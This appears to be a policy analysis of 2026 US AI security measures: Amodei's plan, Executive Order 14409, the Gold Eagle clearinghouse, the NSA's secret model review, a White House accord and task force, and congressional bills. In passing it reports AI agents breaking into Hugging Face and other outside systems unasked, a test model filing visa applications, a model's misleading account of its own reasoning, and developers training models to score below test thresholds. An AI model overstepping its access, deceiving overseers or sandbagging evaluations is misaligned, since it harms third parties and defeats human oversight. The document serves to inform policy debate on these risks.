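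The size of real botnets supports her. The four that the authorities acted against in March had infected a total of 3 million devices, or about one in 7,000 of the roughly 20 billion online. But an attacker could cause enormous damage without controlling every device. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would only have to break into a few widely used software providers. In 2024, a single faulty update from a security firm accidentally grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Amodei's phrase about the entire internet is therefore probably an exaggeration, but his figure for the damage is more plausible.

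Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost of running the agents. An ordinary botnet costs its operator little once it exists, because the owners of the hijacked devices pay for the electricity. A swarm of AI agents also needs a model and powerful computers. The company that runs a commercial model can cut off the swarm's access, and someone has to pay for the computing if the swarm uses an open-weight model. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The constraint would be much weaker if the agents could run on powerful hijacked servers, but secure software would largely prevent them from hijacking those servers.

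Other critics dispute what happened at Hugging Face. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told ABC News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that their isolation was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called it negligence. Both may be right about the isolation, but if agents learn in training to attack companies that nobody asked them to attack, they are misaligned in the sense used here, whoever is to blame.

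Secure software would make the world much safer from the hacking that Amodei forecasts, but none of the three steps in his plan involves fixing software. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to do this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard those agreements would be to verify.

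One argument for slowing AI development is that a handful of companies could do it within a year if they agreed to, whereas owners cannot replace millions of old cameras and routers in that time. Another is that agents that could not build a botnet would still be misaligned and might find another way to cause harm. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. He says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangerous behaviour of later ones.

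The later steps of the plan are much harder than the first. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support to be legal. A slowdown by American companies would give Chinese companies time to catch up unless they slowed down too. It would also give thieves more time to steal models already trained, so companies that slow down would need better security than they have now.

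## The US executive order of June 2026

The later steps of Amodei's plan would need support from governments. When he published the plan in September, the US government already had a policy on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, which dealt almost entirely with hacking. President Trump had signed it on June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### What Trump ordered

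*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) commits the government to working with companies to modernise computer systems and "harden them against external threats". The order has two main parts.

The first is a clearinghouse for software flaws. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could choose to join. The clearinghouse would keep members from duplicating each other's scans, check that reported flaws were real, decide which to fix first and coordinate how patches are distributed.

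The second part is a voluntary review of new models. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask for this decision while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. This follows the pattern of Project Glasswing, with the government getting access first.

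Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to partners, though many accounts describe them as coming before its public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on April 7 and released a model of the same class to the public on June 9. Under the order's timetable, the government could have had access from March 8, 93 days before the public release. The order doesn't make clear when the 30 days would start if a developer released a model to the public without giving it to partners first.

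Several smaller provisions also concern hacking. Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Blank expected organisations like these to stay unpatched for years. Officials also had to look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities, hire more cybersecurity specialists, and prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

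The order doesn't mention biological weapons, gives the health department no role, and doesn't address AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. Its section on prosecution covers people who use AI to commit crimes. That section would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, because US computer crime laws generally require intent and nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack the company.

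This policy is close to Sacks's argument that defenders should get the models early and fix the flaws first. It goes further than he did by giving the government a regular way to examine models before release.

### The postponed signing

Officials had reportedly argued for months over how to respond to AI-powered hacking, according to law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Trump planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several prominent technology executives had objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) says the concern was that the order might stifle innovation.

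Accounts differ on how much the order changed in the two weeks before Trump signed it. SiliconANGLE calls the final order narrower than the version he had been due to sign. But *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes it as "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico published on May 22. Both could be right if a few changed words made a large difference, or if Politico's draft already included the changes.

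The final text reassured the industry. Developers do not have to submit their models, and under one clause, nothing in the section on model review authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing them.

The government has been less hands-off in practice. That summer it cut off access to Mythos 5, and a company that saw this may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

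### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House (2026) announced that infrastructure companies and open-source projects had helped build a system for patching flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". Gold Eagle had already begun to collect and rank flaws, but the announcement did not name the companies or give a number of patches. The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* called it "light on how it actually works".

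A clearinghouse could still help by removing duplicate reports. Suppose a widely used library has 100 flaws and five companies scan it separately, each finding 60 at random. The volunteers who maintain the library would receive 300 reports covering about 99 flaws, so they would have to read, compare and close about 200 duplicates. The overlap would probably be larger in practice, since companies using similar models will tend to find the same flaws. If Gold Eagle merged the reports before sending them on, it would reduce the load on maintainers, who had become the bottleneck in Project Glasswing.

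Ranking the flaws would also help. Attackers use only a small share of published flaws, so a hospital with one technician needs to know which three patches to install this week. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

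Gold Eagle cannot install the patches, though. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to update their systems, but it has no such power over schools or libraries. The PaperCut attacks began after Gold Eagle had opened. PaperCut had already published an advisory and released a fixed version, so a clearinghouse could have done little except repeat the warning.

The order also gives the clearinghouse the task of coordinating the distribution of patches, which would include spreading updates over several days and fixing the most dangerous flaws first. Senator Warner linked the November outages to rushed patching. If patching did cause them, Gold Eagle was not yet coordinating it well four months after its launch.

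The NSA's part in the clearinghouse is a different concern, because the agency both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and it needs unfixed flaws to break in. A central list of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be valuable to the agency's hackers and to anyone who stole it. NotPetya spread with an exploit stolen from the NSA. The order directs the clearinghouse to get flaws fixed but sets no limit on how long the government may keep one secret.

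### An unpublished review

Officials had until August 1 to design the review of new models. In August they discussed a framework with the leading developers and chose not to publish it. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that can see the details. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow there, objected that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" and would not hear about harmful capabilities the tests revealed.

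A columnist at Semafor agreed that secret safety tests would be unacceptable for medicines or cars, but thought the critics were mistaken about what the government was hiding. He argued that "there isn't a ball to hide yet", because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and private companies know more about the subject than the government. He thought the review was useful mainly because it gave the government early notice of new hacking abilities, for both defence and attack. He added that the government would want to keep that information private anyway.

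This account is plausible, but if it is right, the review is much less of a safety measure. An agency benefits from learning in March what a model can do to foreign networks, even if the model goes on sale unchanged in April.

Developers who knew the test questions could train their models to score below the threshold, which is a good reason to keep the questions secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts that the tests will be classified, but objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The article, by Mingyan Liu, proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, should check the assessments. These centres do not depend on AI companies for money. Liu also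 wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", because the order has none and a small utility that wants early access to a model cannot tell whether it qualifies.

Semafor also cites a Politico report that the review would cover only the most advanced American models and exempt cheaper ones. The PaperCut attacker used a cheap Chinese model, and Epoch AI broke into Firefox with another. The review can therefore help warn defenders what attackers will be able to do some months later, when open-weight models catch up, but it has no influence over the models that many of those attackers will use.

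### The Accord and the task force

By late September, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models entered outside systems without authorisation or reached beyond their test environments. Washington responded on September 29 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which can see the August framework, is not on the list.

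*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team should check that monitoring. An outside auditor should check both, and an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The checks should cover biological and chemical threats as well as cyberattacks. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. All of this applies during training, whereas the June order covered the weeks before release.

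As written, the Accord closes most of the gaps in the order. But it is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the first two layers would probably not have been enough at OpenAI, because people inside the company had noticed the danger but could not make anyone act on it.

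On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). All four report directly to Trump and his chief of staff. The group has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). CISA, the agency that normally works with the owners of critical infrastructure, has no visible role in it, which Geller (2026) considers a weakness in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

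The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". If the advisers are the council that Sacks co-chairs, he will help judge the wider risks, though he has called fear of them a panic. Michael is also building a system for companies to warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and similar incidents. The task force's first case was a test model from Anthropic that had submitted visa applications, a problem of behaviour rather than insecure software. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

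In early December the White House announced that the six companies would hire their outside auditors by December 31. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to keep that company happy, which is the same conflict of interest that Liu wanted to avoid in the government's tests.

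Biology and autonomous behaviour have therefore entered US policy since June, but they have not entered the government's own test of new models:

| Measure | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Unintended behaviour | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order and August review | Yes | No | No | The NSA and other agencies |
| September Accord | Yes | Yes | Yes | The companies, their boards and their auditors |
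| October task force | Study commissioned | Study commissioned | Study commissioned, with incident reports | Presidential advisers, and officials who receive the reports |

(The entries for the August review rest on the order and on press reports, since the framework is secret.)

### The case for starting with hacking

Hacking is much easier to measure than the other dangers. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy network took a median of 15 hours each, and at the end the model either controlled the network or did not. An agency could run hundreds of such tests within the 30-day review. The largest laboratory trial of AI's help to novices in biology lasted eight weeks, and the models it tested were out of date by the time the results appeared. If officials had waited for an equally clear test of biological risk, there might have been no review in 2026.

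The government also had people who could do the work, since the NSA employs skilled hackers and CISA has years of experience handling software flaws. Arrangements made for cyber tests can later serve other purposes, because testing a model for biological risks also requires access before release, secure computers, and confidentiality agreements. There is some support for this argument, as four months after the order a task force of officials from intelligence, defence and other agencies was asking about biosecurity and control.

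The order probably did not cause this change, however. The Accord followed a series of incidents involving the companies' own models, and the companies might have signed it without the order. The order did steer hiring and a search for grant money towards cybersecurity. So few people work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis that even a small share of that effort could have made a large difference there.

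### What a hacking test misses

The general improvements that made Mythos Preview good at hacking could also help someone planning a biological attack. A general-purpose model that crosses the NSA's hacking threshold is therefore more likely than most models to be dangerous in other ways.

But this only selects the models. Once the NSA has designated one, the order does not direct anyone to examine it for anything except hacking, so an official could have a model for 30 days and never ask it about biological viruses.

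Specialised models are a greater problem. The tools that redesigned ricin to evade DNA screening produce protein sequences, so they would score zero on a hacking test however good they became at designing toxins.

A test of ability also cannot show how a model will behave. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 did severe harm more than twice as often as its successor, Mythos 5.1. Two models with almost the same score on the NSA's test could behave very differently. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that would surely fall below any threshold for frontier hacking.

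The timing of the review leaves the largest gap. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release, so the 30-day review period before release would never have started. OpenAI could have asked the government to assess the model during development, as the order allows, but would have had little reason to. Developers now use unreleased models to write their code and do much of their research, and a misaligned model could do damage during that work, months before anyone outside the company was due to see it. The Accord's checks apply during training, but the company carries them out or pays for them.

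Officials and companies were discussing all the other risks by October, so the focus on hacking has not kept them off the agenda. But it has affected who examines them, because the government itself tests models for hacking and relies on the developers for everything else.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Some researchers feared that "security" would gradually come to mean only the dangers that interest intelligence agencies.

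That has not happened to the most severe risks. The institute is best known in 2026 for its hacking tests, but it also reported Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions on the live internet, which were a failure of the model's behaviour. In July 2025, five months after it changed its name, it launched a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, covers biology and chemistry, models' ability to copy themselves, the strength of safeguards, and people's emotional reliance on chatbots.

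The remit mattered more than the new name, and Kyle defined it by how serious a danger was. He explicitly excluded bias, but loss of control remained because it is both severe and a threat to security. The US order, by contrast, makes hacking part of its definition of a covered model, so officials who wanted to designate a model for its skill in biology would have to change the order or work outside it.

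The United States also has a body whose tasks include assessing biological and chemical risks as well as cyber risks. It is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI is part of NIST, and the order gives NIST only a consulting role in designing the review. The government could probably broaden its tests fairly quickly by giving CAISI a larger role in them.

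### Proposals for a broader review

Three bills in Congress would go well beyond the order. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both of these bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

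The draft SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with bipartisan support, most directly addresses what the order misses. Government testers would work inside AI companies and examine models before the companies used them internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against others, so OpenAI might have had to compensate Hugging Face. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research.

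This would be difficult for a government that has only just learned to test models for hacking. Testers inside a company would need to judge whether a partly trained model was safe to use, and the experiments with Claude Mythos 5 showed that a model's own account of its reasoning can be very misleading. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. A weak test could also do harm if companies treated passing it as proof that a model was safe.

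Hashim and colleagues report that in early December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Their concern goes well beyond software flaws, which is notable because OpenAI's agents had broken into another firm five months earlier. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the details, because a standard it can easily meet might be expensive for a smaller competitor.

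Even if Congress passes the SAFE AI Act, most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If it became law in January 2027, its tests would begin in July 2028. Amodei thinks a swarm of misaligned agents could become able to take over much of the internet at least ten months earlier. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders halting a model almost immediately after the act became law. But until the act's tests began, the secretary would have to decide when to do so based largely on hacking tests and whatever the companies and their auditors chose to report.
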